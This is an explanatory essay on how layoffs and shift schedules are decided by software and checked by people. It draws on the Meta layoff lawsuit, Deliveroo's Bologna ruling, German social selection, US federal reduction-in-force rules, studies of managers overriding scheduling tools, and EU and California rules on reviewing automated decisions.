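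Meta denies nearly all of this. Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department, gave the court a sworn declaration that business leaders had made the selections using documented, neutral criteria. She listed job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She stated that no AI system made a selection and that leave and disability played no part. Meta has also denied basing dismissals or performance reviews on people's AI usage.

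The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Meta's own list of criteria includes past performance ratings. If a manager marked someone down for months spent on leave, that absence could affect the layoff decision through the rating, even if people made every decision and no one looked at a productivity score. Establishing whether Meta used AI would therefore not settle whether leave counted against anyone. Software that compared output over the right months might have treated leave-takers better than their managers did.

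The number of plaintiffs also can't show whether Meta dismissed leave-takers at a higher rate than comparable colleagues. If 5% of employees had taken protected leave in the past year, a layoff of about 8,000 people that ignored leave entirely would still have included about 400 of them. Meta holds the records needed to compare the rates.

### What the judge decided

On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order that would have stopped Meta from completing the dismissals. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which under the test he applied is a lower bar than showing that they would probably win. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you ...*, a Reuters analysis by Wiessner, quotes his explanation of their difficulty: "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Without evidence to rebut Meta's account, he considered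 himself bound to accept it for the time being, but he did not find that it was true. According to *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026), he wrote that the exchange of evidence in arbitration would be needed to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible.

Orrick also had to consider whether the harm could be repaired later. The plaintiffs named five losses: health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares, immigration status, and the chance to undo the layoff once it was final. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he considered four of these reparable, because an arbitrator could award damages or back pay. But he wrote that the harm to immigration status was likely irreparable. Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored, and each would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain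 by July 23 how and why it had selected those four plaintiffs.

A court asks whether money can make up for a loss because it is deciding whether to act immediately. A firm choosing whom to dismiss has reason to consider the same losses more broadly. Back pay two years later won't restore a course of treatment that a worker stopped when her insurance ended. Few scoring systems will record that a particular worker has 60 days to leave the country.

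The plaintiffs next sought a longer-lasting order, a preliminary injunction. Meta argued in August that granting one would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said he would probably refuse. The evidence so far did not persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff in arbitration (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). A refusal would not settle whether Meta's selection penalized leave.

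The public may never learn the answer because Meta's employees, like most US workers, had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers in other cases, told Wiessner that even someone who proved a system was discriminatory could not share the evidence with colleagues. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, expects the decisions to be confidential and to set little precedent.

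The legal argument doesn't depend on AI. US law forbids employers to count protected family or medical leave against a worker. The plaintiffs also rely on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job doesn't require it. They argue that scoring absences as low output disadvantages women more, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but workers can still bring them, as Ortutay and Olson point out. California rules that took effect in October 2025 ban automated decision systems that have a disparate impact by sex or disability, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*.

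### Rankings in Bologna and Perm

An Italian court has ruled on a similar question about access to shifts rather than dismissal. Until November 2020, Deliveroo's food delivery riders in Italy could book their hours for the coming week through an app. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, describes how the app let riders with the highest scores book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., by which time the best hours were often gone.

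A rider's score had two parts. "Participation" counted how often she was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. "Reliability" fell if she booked a session and neither cancelled it at least 24 hours ahead nor logged in within 15 minutes of its start. The software treated riders the same way whether they had overslept, were ill or were on strike.

Three local unions sued Deliveroo. The company replied that riders could log in and wait for orders without booking a session, and that those who did book could cancel until the session started without harming their scores. By the time of the ruling, Deliveroo had stopped using the scores to decide who could book first, and it asked the court to close the case. The judge refused because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages, which a change to the software could not provide (Tribunale di Bologna,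 2021).

In December 2020 the court found the system discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling and pay the unions 50,000 euros. The judge based this finding on the algorithm's effects on riders who missed a session, without seeing how it worked inside. She also noted that Deliveroo had made exceptions for some injuries and app faults, so the company could consider reasons for missing a session when it chose to. Deliveroo said afterwards that the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model" it no longer used, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

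The ruling helps the Meta plaintiffs' argument only by analogy. The judge relied mainly on the right to strike, which he or she treated as a matter of protected belief, and cited illness and childcare as further examples of absences the software ignored. The unions could also sue on behalf of riders as a group, and the scoring rules were largely undisputed. The Meta workers each have to proceed alone, and the two sides disagree about whether the scores played any part.

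In August 2021, Aleksandr Agapitov, the founder of the video game payments company Xsolla, dismissed about 150 people, mostly in the Russian city of Perm. In an email that the trade press published, he told them that his big data team had analysed their activity in Jira and Confluence (programs for tracking tasks and sharing notes), Gmail, chats, documents and dashboards, and had tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive".

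Activity of this kind is a poor proxy for contribution. An engineer who spends a morning working out a fault on paper leaves fewer digital records than one who sends 40 messages about it, and a salesperson on the phone may leave none. In his email, Agapitov did not give the weights or explain how the team had treated leave or differences between jobs, so a worker who thought the tag was wrong had nothing to check it against. He did at least tell people which records he had used, which the Meta plaintiffs are still trying to establish in their own case.

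### German social selection

In Germany, employers who cut jobs for business reasons have to rank comparable workers by how badly dismissal would hurt them. The Protection Against Unfair Dismissal Act sets four criteria for this "social selection" (*Sozialauswahl*), which are length of service, age, dependants whom the worker is legally obliged to support, and severe disability. The criteria do not include performance.

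The pool consists of workers at the same site and level whom the employer could move into one another's jobs without changing their contracts. The employer may give points for each factor. In 1990 the Federal Labour Court accepted a scheme with these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 1 per year, up to 55 |
| Service | 1 per year for the first ten years, then 2 per year, ignoring service after age 55 |
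| Spouse | 8 |
| Each dependent child | 4 |
| Severe disability | 5, or more for higher degrees of disability |

Suppose a firm has three workers in interchangeable jobs and needs only two of them. Anna is 52, single and childless, and has worked there for six years. Bernd is 38, married with two children, and has worked there for 14 years. Carla is 45 and single, has worked there for nine years, and has a disability of the lowest degree that qualifies as severe.

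| | Age | Service | Family | Disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 52 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Bernd | 38 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 0 | 72 |
| Carla | 45 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 59 |

Anna has the fewest points, so the firm dismisses her. The method has the same form as the optimization problems that schedule shifts. Let $s_i$ be a worker's points, and let $y_i$ equal 1 if the firm dismisses her and 0 if not. To cut $k$ jobs, the firm chooses the $y_i$ that

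$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i s_i\, y_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i y_i = k.$$

Ranking employees by activity solves the same problem with logged output in place of $s_i$. The German scheme puts an estimate of human cost in the objective, and anyone can read its trade-offs. One child counts as much as four years of age, and a spouse as much as two children. If Anna thinks these trade-offs are wrong, she can argue against them. She is also entitled to ask the employer for its reasons for the selection, and can check her own points against her contract.

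The quality of the result depends on the weights, though, and Anna loses her job by one point. Without the points for disability, Carla would have had 54 and lost hers instead. The values came from litigation and bargaining, not from estimates of how much dismissal harms different people. A lone parent with two children gets 8 points for family, while a married colleague with two children and a well-paid spouse gets 16, although dismissal would probably hurt the lone parent's household more. Savings and an elderly neighbour who depends on the worker don't affect the score.

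Age is also a rough guide to how much a worker loses by being dismissed. Older workers usually find it harder to get a new job, and in 2008 the Federal Labour Court accepted this as a reason why points for age don't breach the European ban on age discrimination. But a 65-year-old who can soon draw a full pension may lose less than a 55-year-old. In 2022 the court ruled that employers may count a full pension against a worker who already draws it or can do so within two years, unless it is the special pension for severely disabled people.

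### Exemptions and critics

The law leaves out many dismissals. It generally doesn't cover firms with ten or fewer employees, or anyone in the first six months of a job. Other workers are excluded from the comparison because separate laws protect them more strongly. An employer normally needs a public authority's approval to dismiss someone who is pregnant or on parental leave, a limit that would have removed many of the Meta plaintiffs from the pool. Dismissing Carla would also need the approval of a public office for disabled workers.

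A larger exemption lets an employer leave someone out of social selection because of her knowledge, skills or performance, if keeping her serves a legitimate business interest. If Anna is the only one of the three who can repair an essential machine, the firm can exempt her, and Carla then has the lowest total. The courts expect a stronger business reason the more the exemption hurts the person dismissed instead.

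The employer may also preserve a balanced age structure. Suppose it has 30 workers, ten under 35, ten between 35 and 49, and ten aged 50 or over, and has to dismiss six. Under a single ranking, all six would probably come from the youngest group. If the firm ranks each age group separately, it dismisses two from each. This addresses the complaint that social selection makes young people bear the burden of every downturn, but a 55-year-old with 80 points can then lose her job while a 30-year-old with 35 points keeps his.

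Employer-side critics object that a shrinking firm most needs its best people and has to defend every exemption in court. Many firms avoid the problem by paying people to leave voluntarily. Critics on the workers' side worry more about lists naming the employees to be dismissed. If the employer and the works council, the staff's elected body, agree on such a list as part of a restructuring, courts overturn the selection only for gross errors. Courts are similarly lenient about the weights in a negotiated points scheme, so how well the procedure protects workers then depends largely on how well their representatives bargain.

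The Federal Labour Court has also made the scheme more mechanical. Since a 2006 ruling, an employer may apply an acceptable points scheme without a final review of each case. The same ruling ended a doctrine under which a single error could let several dismissed workers win their cases. An error in the points now helps a worker only if she would have kept her job under a correct calculation, as Anna would if the employer had left out two years of her service.

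A mechanical scheme is easy to put into software, but a program could then try every defensible pool and every boundary between age groups until it found a combination that dismissed the people the firm wanted to lose, while still applying the points correctly. Moving a boundary from 50 to 48 can change who ranks last in two groups. The firm should fix the pool and the age boundaries before it calculates any scores, and keep a dated record showing that it did.

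### How the US government ranks its own staff

US federal agencies also follow published rules when they cut jobs through a "reduction in force". A statute requires the rules to take into account type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance. Part 351 of the federal personnel regulations uses these factors to rank employees for retention.

An agency first defines the competitive area, a part of the organization in a particular place, and groups interchangeable jobs within it. Career staff rank highest for retention, followed by those still on probation or in their first years of service, then people on most kinds of temporary appointment. Within each group, veterans with a serious service-related disability come first, then other eligible veterans, then everyone else. Length of service decides the order only within these subgroups, so a veteran with four years in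 a career post outranks a colleague with 25 years and no military service.

Performance counts as extra years of service. Under a five-level rating system, the top rating is worth 20 years, the next 16 and "fully successful" 12, and an employee is credited with the average for their last three ratings, rounded up. An employee with 12 years' service and three "fully successful" ratings therefore has a total of 24 years. An otherwise equal employee with six years' service, two top ratings and one at the next level has 25.

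$$12 + \frac{12+12+12}{3} = 24 \qquad\qquad 6 + \frac{20+20+16}{3} \approx 6 + 19 = 25$$

The agency keeps the newer employee. Among people rated "fully successful" or better, a higher rating can offset up to eight years of service. Ratings below "fully successful" add no years, so an employee with three top ratings outranks one with three ratings below that level and 19 more years of service. The trade-off is as explicit as the German one. But the formula reflects human cost only indirectly, through length of service, and leaves out children, age and any disability unrelated to military service.

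The federal rules handle missing data well. An employee with no rating in the past four years, perhaps because of long absences, gets credit for the most common rating in comparable jobs. This rule treats a gap in the records as missing information rather than a failure to work, and a firm that ranks people on output could copy it.

Most pressure to change the layoff order has come from people who want performance to count for more. In a 2018 executive order, President Trump told agencies to put performance ahead of length of service where they could. President Biden revoked that executive order in 2021, and Trump revoked Biden's revocation in 2025. The effect of giving performance more weight would depend on the ratings, which barely distinguish between employees at the lower end. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies rated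 about 99% of permanent staff "fully successful" or better in 2013. If managers knew that ratings would decide the next layoff, they might start to use the lower grades, fairly or not.

The larger change since 2025 has been in how agencies use the rules. In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in force (Executive Order 14210). A California court blocked the plans, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in July at the Department of Justice's request (*Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, 2025). Agencies often closed entire offices. The Education Department, for example, shut seven of the 12 regional offices of its civil rights branch. When everyone in a competitive area loses their job, the order of retention protects no one, because the choice of area has already determined who is dismissed.

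Even an accurate rule can select the wrong people if the records it uses contain errors. In June 2025, seven former employees of the Department of Health and Human Services sued, alleging that it had dismissed people using personnel data full of errors, including performance ratings lower than the ones they had received. Under an open formula, an employee can work out whether a wrong rating led to her dismissal, but she still needs someone with the power to correct it. Federal employees have been able to appeal such errors to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which writes the layoff rules, proposed to decide those appeals itself.

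## Review by managers, workers and outside bodies

An appeal helps a wrongly dismissed employee only if the person who hears it can find the error and reverse the decision. The same condition applies when a manager approves a schedule, a worker disputes it, or an inspector asks how the firm produced it, so a firm can have all these checks and still end up with exactly the decisions its software proposed.

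### What makes review change a decision

A reviewer can improve on the software's decisions only if she has information the software lacks. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes warehouse managers who correct workers' recorded data to match what was happening on the floor. If a conveyor jams for 20 minutes, for example, the log shows that a worker handled no items, and someone who was there has to explain why. Workers depend on their managers choosing to make these corrections, and the study also found that managers ended up as the only source of unpredictability for workers.

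Review also takes time. A manager with an hour to approve 40 schedule changes has 90 seconds for each, too little to phone a worker and ask whether she can find a sitter. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, reports that when managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode the prices its software recommended, their overrides varied with their workload and with the performance measure they were shown.

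A reviewer needs the authority to reject a system's decisions, but earlier decisions may have left her few alternatives. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* quotes a manager who typed "new hire" into the schedule in place of a name, hoping to fill the job before the week began. She could edit the schedule freely but didn't have enough staff to fill it.

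Managers also need to be able to refuse the system's recommendations without being penalised. A manager who lets a cashier finish a published shift on a quiet afternoon makes her own labour costs look worse. If head office ranks managers on those costs, she will do this less often.

The last condition is that the firm keeps a record of what the software proposed, what the reviewer changed, and why. Without it, the firm can't tell whether a manager thought about a case before agreeing or just clicked through the list.

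Weaknesses in the first four conditions multiply. Suppose the software proposes 100 harmful schedule changes. The manager knows something relevant about 60 of them, has time to look at half of those, and feels free to refuse 80% of the ones she looks at. She stops

$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 24.$$

Removing all fear of refusing would raise that to 30. Giving her enough time to look at every case she knows about would raise it to 48. A firm should therefore find out which condition is weakest before it spends money on training or new procedures.

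Better software can make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who has less reason to make an effort as the software's advice improves. In his experiment, professional recruiters judged job applications less accurately with a higher-quality algorithm than with a weaker one. For example, if each check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer finds an error every two and a half hours on average when one proposal in ten is wrong, but only every 25 hours when one in 100 is. A firm can keep reviewers alert by adding a few proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes any they miss before the schedule goes out.

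### Managers who override the software

Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo examined whether head office should let managers override software that forecasts demand and schedules labour. They used five years of records from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, according to Harvard Business School. Kwon (2024) summarizes the work in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, writing that managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool.

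Managers may override scheduling software often. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites a Harvard write-up of a study of 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode 84% of them. Indeavor, which sells workforce software, blames inaccurate data about skills and absences. That is plausible, but managers would also override a schedule if its objective left out something they cared about, or if they wanted to give their friends the best shifts. The override rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

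A gain in productivity also doesn't show that the overrides helped workers. Suppose a manager replaces a new hire with her fastest cashier on a busy Saturday. Sales per labour hour go up, and the new hire loses four hours' pay. If the manager instead gives a student the evening off before an exam, sales may not change. A productivity study would count the first override as a success and miss the benefit to the student. Another chapter of Kwon's dissertation argues that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence and may harm employees' wellbeing, so overrides that match staff to demand more closely could also do harm.

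George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes an experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a US retailer whose software flagged slow-selling car parts for removal from its shops. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. To test whether the buyers were right, the researchers had some stores follow their overrides and a random selection of others ignore them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

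Buyers' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. But for parts new to the market, overrides raised it by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for the software to use, while buyers can ask suppliers what is selling. The overall result was negative because most parts were older, and overrides reduced profit on those.

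A firm could apply this result to schedules by giving managers more influence over decisions where they have better information than the software. The software has data on last year's Saturday traffic, while the manager knows that one of her staff is looking after a sick parent. She should probably have more say over who works than over the forecast of customer numbers.

Managers don't always recognize when they know more than the model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a study in which managers' discretion improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand. Yet managers were only slightly more likely to override the model for those parts. The odds were 5.71% higher, so if they overrode 50% of the recommendations for other parts, they would override 51.4% for volatile ones.

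A trial of work assignment in Peru was more favourable to managers. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency to receive case lists from either their managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers randomized separately, increased it by about 4 points. An agency that introduced both changes at once might see almost no difference in timely completion and fail to notice the loss from automating assignment.

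All of these studies measure overrides by commercial or operational results, so none of them shows whether managers protect workers. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* notes that even a better forecast may not bring a better commercial result. Workers may not want managers to have more discretion. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that warehouse pickers considered work assignment fairer when an algorithm did it than when a manager did.

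A firm could adapt the car-parts experiment to answer the missing question of how managers' schedule overrides affect workers. It would follow the overrides in some stores and ignore them in others, then compare late cancellations, short rests and workers' sleep as well as sales. Every store would have to follow overrides made for safety, so the trial could test only those made for other reasons.

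### Amazon's plan to restrict overrides

Amazon has been testing software that decides where warehouse staff work, and some managers keep bypassing it. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation, describes one system that calculates staffing and another that recommends moving people between areas. Internal planning documents describe a plan to expand to dozens of North American sites, which could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

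Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that managers ignored the software's recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. Some wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output, or thought the work needed more people than the software allowed. They complained that it missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon's documents also describe managers who overstaffed their areas and hid hours by editing time records.

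These overrides may have protected workers even when managers made them for other reasons, because extra people usually mean a slower pace for everyone. That protection would disappear if Amazon enforced the software's numbers, unless the software allowed for injuries and fatigue. But when managers hide hours in the time records, no one can work out how many people a task needs, so the next forecast will be too low.

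The documents make enforcement the goal for 2026, on the grounds that Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, constant overrides seemed to keep the system from working properly. The car-parts trial shows that a firm can measure accuracy by ignoring overrides at randomly chosen sites for a limited time, without ending them everywhere.

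Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document. It also called the savings theoretical.

### When a court looked for the human

Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal lost access to their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Several went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

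Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialized risk team decided what to do. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear, for instance, what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions.

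The ruling required the company to prove human involvement. European data protection authorities had already advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change a decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at will find it hard to prove any of this. Meta, which says its business leaders chose whom to dismiss, would face similar questions under European law.

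A second ruling on the same day concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, and dealt more with data and pay than with dismissal. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which could affect the work drivers received. Both companies had objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything.

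Winning an explanation did not give the drivers their jobs back, and drivers who rely on the app to pay rent can't wait three years to learn why they lost access to it. In October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber had still not fully complied and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

Later that year, the EU's highest court extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on that score. An employer that buys a ranking from a vendor and nearly always follows it may therefore have trouble arguing that its manager made the decision.

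### Workers who build their own models

Managers and courts usually see a decision after the software has made it, but workers can help choose what the software optimizes. *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021) tested a web tool that let shift workers build models of their scheduling preferences and of the rules they considered fair.

The researchers first interviewed nine shift workers and two managers to find out what mattered. Then 25 other workers, 11 of them in fast food, used the tool while an interviewer watched over a video call. The workers listed their tasks, rated how each task affected them and ranked the tasks. They then chose the schedule features that mattered to them, such as total hours, weekday shifts only, or the same days each week, and rated how important each one was.

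The tool then showed her pairs of imaginary schedules and asked her to choose between them. It used her choices to learn how much weight she gave to each feature. In a standard version of the model, the probability that she chooses schedule A over schedule B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)}}.$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if schedule A has feature $k$ and 0 if not, $b_k$ is the same for schedule B, and $w_k$ is the feature's weight. Suppose a worker's weights are 1.0 for weekday shifts only and 0.4 for long total hours. Schedule A has only weekday shifts, and schedule B has long total hours, including Saturdays. A scores 0.6 higher than B, so under the model she chooses A about 65% of the time.

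A second set of comparisons concerned fairness. The tool described two imaginary colleagues, for example one who was very reliable and one who had received fewer hours than she asked for, and the worker chose who should get priority.

| | Schedule preferences | Fairness rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in predicting workers' choices | 56% | 84% |
| Workers who preferred the learned weights to their own first answers | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

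Guessing would correctly predict 50% of choices between two schedules, so the schedule models were barely useful. One likely reason is that the formula scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. A parent may want more hours only if they fall on weekdays, and no single weight for "more hours" can express that. Lee and colleagues suggest models that allow for such conditions.

Most workers nevertheless preferred the learned schedule model. They paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy score. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that software using these weights would give them schedules they liked. A firm should test the model by offering each worker two real schedules for the following week and checking whether it predicts her choice.

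The exercise was better at helping people work out what they wanted. One participant first prioritized total hours and working the same number of days each week. After the comparisons, she agreed that weekday shifts mattered most to her and that total hours came second to last, and she planned to tell her manager. Workers' preferences also differed widely. Of 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least, so a firm could make some of them better off at no cost by swapping their tasks.

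Rules that workers consider fair can still hurt some of their colleagues. Participants gave most weight to reliability, which the tool defined as turning up on time and rarely cancelling. A parent whose child is often ill will score badly on reliability, as Deliveroo riders did when they missed sessions. During the exercise, participants reduced the weight for colleagues with healthcare or childcare problems, though some didn't know what that feature meant. Weights for other kinds of need tended to increase relative to those for merit.

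The models also don't settle what to do when everyone wants the morning shift. Software can follow different rules for this, but someone has to choose one. Suppose one schedule scores 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 for how well it fits three workers' preferences, and another scores 6 for each worker. The first has the higher total, 20 against 18, but the second treats the workers equally. The three managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed leaned towards equal treatment, and also suggested rotating whose preferences came first.

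The study can't show any effect on wellbeing, because nobody in it worked a schedule based on these models. The group was small, and all three managers made their schedules by hand. Some participants still wanted a person to approve the final result, because they valued being able to explain their circumstances to somebody.

### Choosing the order of rooms, and the shifts

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, to collect cleaners' ideas for changing the software that sets the order in which they clean rooms. Cleaners know about work that the software may leave out, such as pushing a loaded cart to the lift.

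Suppose software orders a cleaner's 14 rooms by when the next guests arrive. She changes floors nine times, at four minutes each, and spends 36 minutes moving her cart. If she chose the order herself and changed floors only twice, she would spend eight minutes. The hotel could still require her to clean two rooms early for guests who are already waiting. She would then save less than 28 minutes, but both she and the hotel would probably be better off than under the original order.

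A housekeeper benefits only if the hotel doesn't respond by giving her a fifteenth room to clean. Some UNITE HERE contracts require notice before a hotel introduces new technology, which gives the union time to bargain over added rooms. A hotel can't tell from workshop ideas whether injuries or fatigue would fall, so it should compare both across floors or sites before and after it changes the system.

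Under self-scheduling, staff choose or propose their own shifts within limits the employer sets. Anne Helene Garde and colleagues followed 28 Danish workplaces for a year, some of which introduced self-scheduling in one of three forms. Staff in some groups reported fewer physical symptoms, less distress or less need to recover after work. The clearest health gains came at workplaces where staff control increased moderately, rather than at those where it increased most. Staff in the group with the most freedom worked more very short and very long shifts.

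Changes in working hours did not statistically explain the health gains, which suggests that control itself mattered. But workplaces were not randomly assigned to self-scheduling, and those keen to try it may have been better managed. The results also come from a country where staff have strong protection. In a US shop, a worker who needs 30 hours to pay the rent may have to choose the shifts nobody else wants.

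The rule for deciding who gets a shift that several workers want matters as much as the right to choose. If the software fills shifts in the order that requests arrive, the best ones go to people who can check their phones when shifts are posted, say at 11 a.m. A firm can instead collect requests for several days and then have the software share out the popular shifts, giving priority to anyone who missed out last time.

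### Works councils

In all of these examples the employer can ignore what workers suggest, but German works councils can block some decisions. Staff can elect a council in a workplace with at least five employees. The employer then needs the council's agreement on when the working day starts and ends, temporary changes to normal hours, and technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

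Such a council meets several of the conditions for effective review. Its members know the workplace, have paid time for council work and have special protection against dismissal. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it assesses artificial intelligence, and the employer pays for the expert. But fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a council. Councils are much more common in large firms, so the share of workers they cover is far larger than the share of workplaces.

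Strong evidence on the effects of this kind of voice comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decision-making. Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared those firms with smaller ones before and after the change. The law had no effect on how many people quit and at most small positive effects on job security, health and pay. Firms did slightly better on survival and productivity. A 2008 extension of workplace representation had similarly small effects.

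These results suggest that worker representation does not damage firms, as some employers fear, but does not transform jobs either. The study did not examine scheduling software, and the Finnish representatives had less power than German works councils, which can veto a schedule. Councils with that veto could have larger effects, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

Most US workers have no such body and need a union to bargain over software. Moneywise reports that Yves Valerus, the LanguageLine interpreter who learned of unpaid days off the evening before, is now part of a group of workers fighting back. Until they win a union contract, the company can listen to them without changing anything.

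### Who may inspect the software

Outside bodies can examine firms where workers have no bargaining power, if the law gives them access. Several recent laws give that access, although some of their main provisions do not apply yet.

| Law | Who can check, and what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Workers can ask for their data and the logic of automated decisions; data protection authorities can investigate | In force since 2018 |
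| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Workers, their representatives and national authorities can get information about automated systems | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
| AI Act, employment rules (EU) | Regulators can demand technical documents and logs | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Digital work systems law (New South Wales) | Union officials with a safety entry permit can inspect systems linked to a suspected breach | Passed in February 2026; access depends on official guidelines |
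| Privacy rules (California) | Workers can ask how a system was used to decide about them; the state privacy agency can investigate | In force, but existing users have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions |
| Civil rights rules (California) | The state can investigate discrimination; employers must keep the data for four years | In force since October 2025 |

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to meeting the conditions for effective review. Companies that organize work through apps must have enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people need training and the authority to override decisions, and the company may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must get written reasons and can ask for a review, and the company must reply within two weeks.

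The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the systems' effects on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations would give an authority a series of records to compare. The rules cover platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, but not a supermarket that schedules its own cashiers with similar software. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so a rider in a country that missed the deadline for passing that law may have to wait for these protections.

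The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems as high-risk if firms use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits. Ordinary employers will have to tell workers before using such a system, appoint competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions.

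Many scheduling programs may escape the high-risk rules even after 2027. A program that uses only forecast demand, wages and availability doesn't allocate work on the basis of anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude some conventional mathematical optimization from the definition of AI. The Act's protection for a worker who loses a shift could therefore depend on whether an integer program or a neural network made the schedule, even though the effect on her is the same.

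New South Wales instead builds on workplace safety law. Its definition of a digital work system covers algorithms, automation and online platforms as well as AI. Employers must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system doesn't allocate work in a way that endangers health and safety. They must consider whether it creates excessive workloads or surveillance, unreasonable performance measures, or discrimination. An inspector could therefore ask directly about a warehouse's pace of work without having to prove how the software works.

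California's privacy rules cover decisions on hiring, work assignments, pay, promotion and dismissal, but only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to count as having human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the standard in the Uber case. An employer that meets California's test does not have to give workers the notices or explanations the rules otherwise require, even if its reviewers rarely disagree with the software.

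A broader California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have banned employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it would require notices even from businesses that used harmless tools. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor in 2026.

### What employers object to, and what is known

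Employers' most practical objection is the cost of staff time. If a chain's software makes 10,000 schedule changes a day, reviewing each one for five minutes would take 833 hours, or the full working day of more than 100 people. No firm will do that, and if a law required it, reviewers would click "approve" without examining the changes. A sensible rule would require individual review of every dismissal and every large loss of hours, but only a random sample of small changes.

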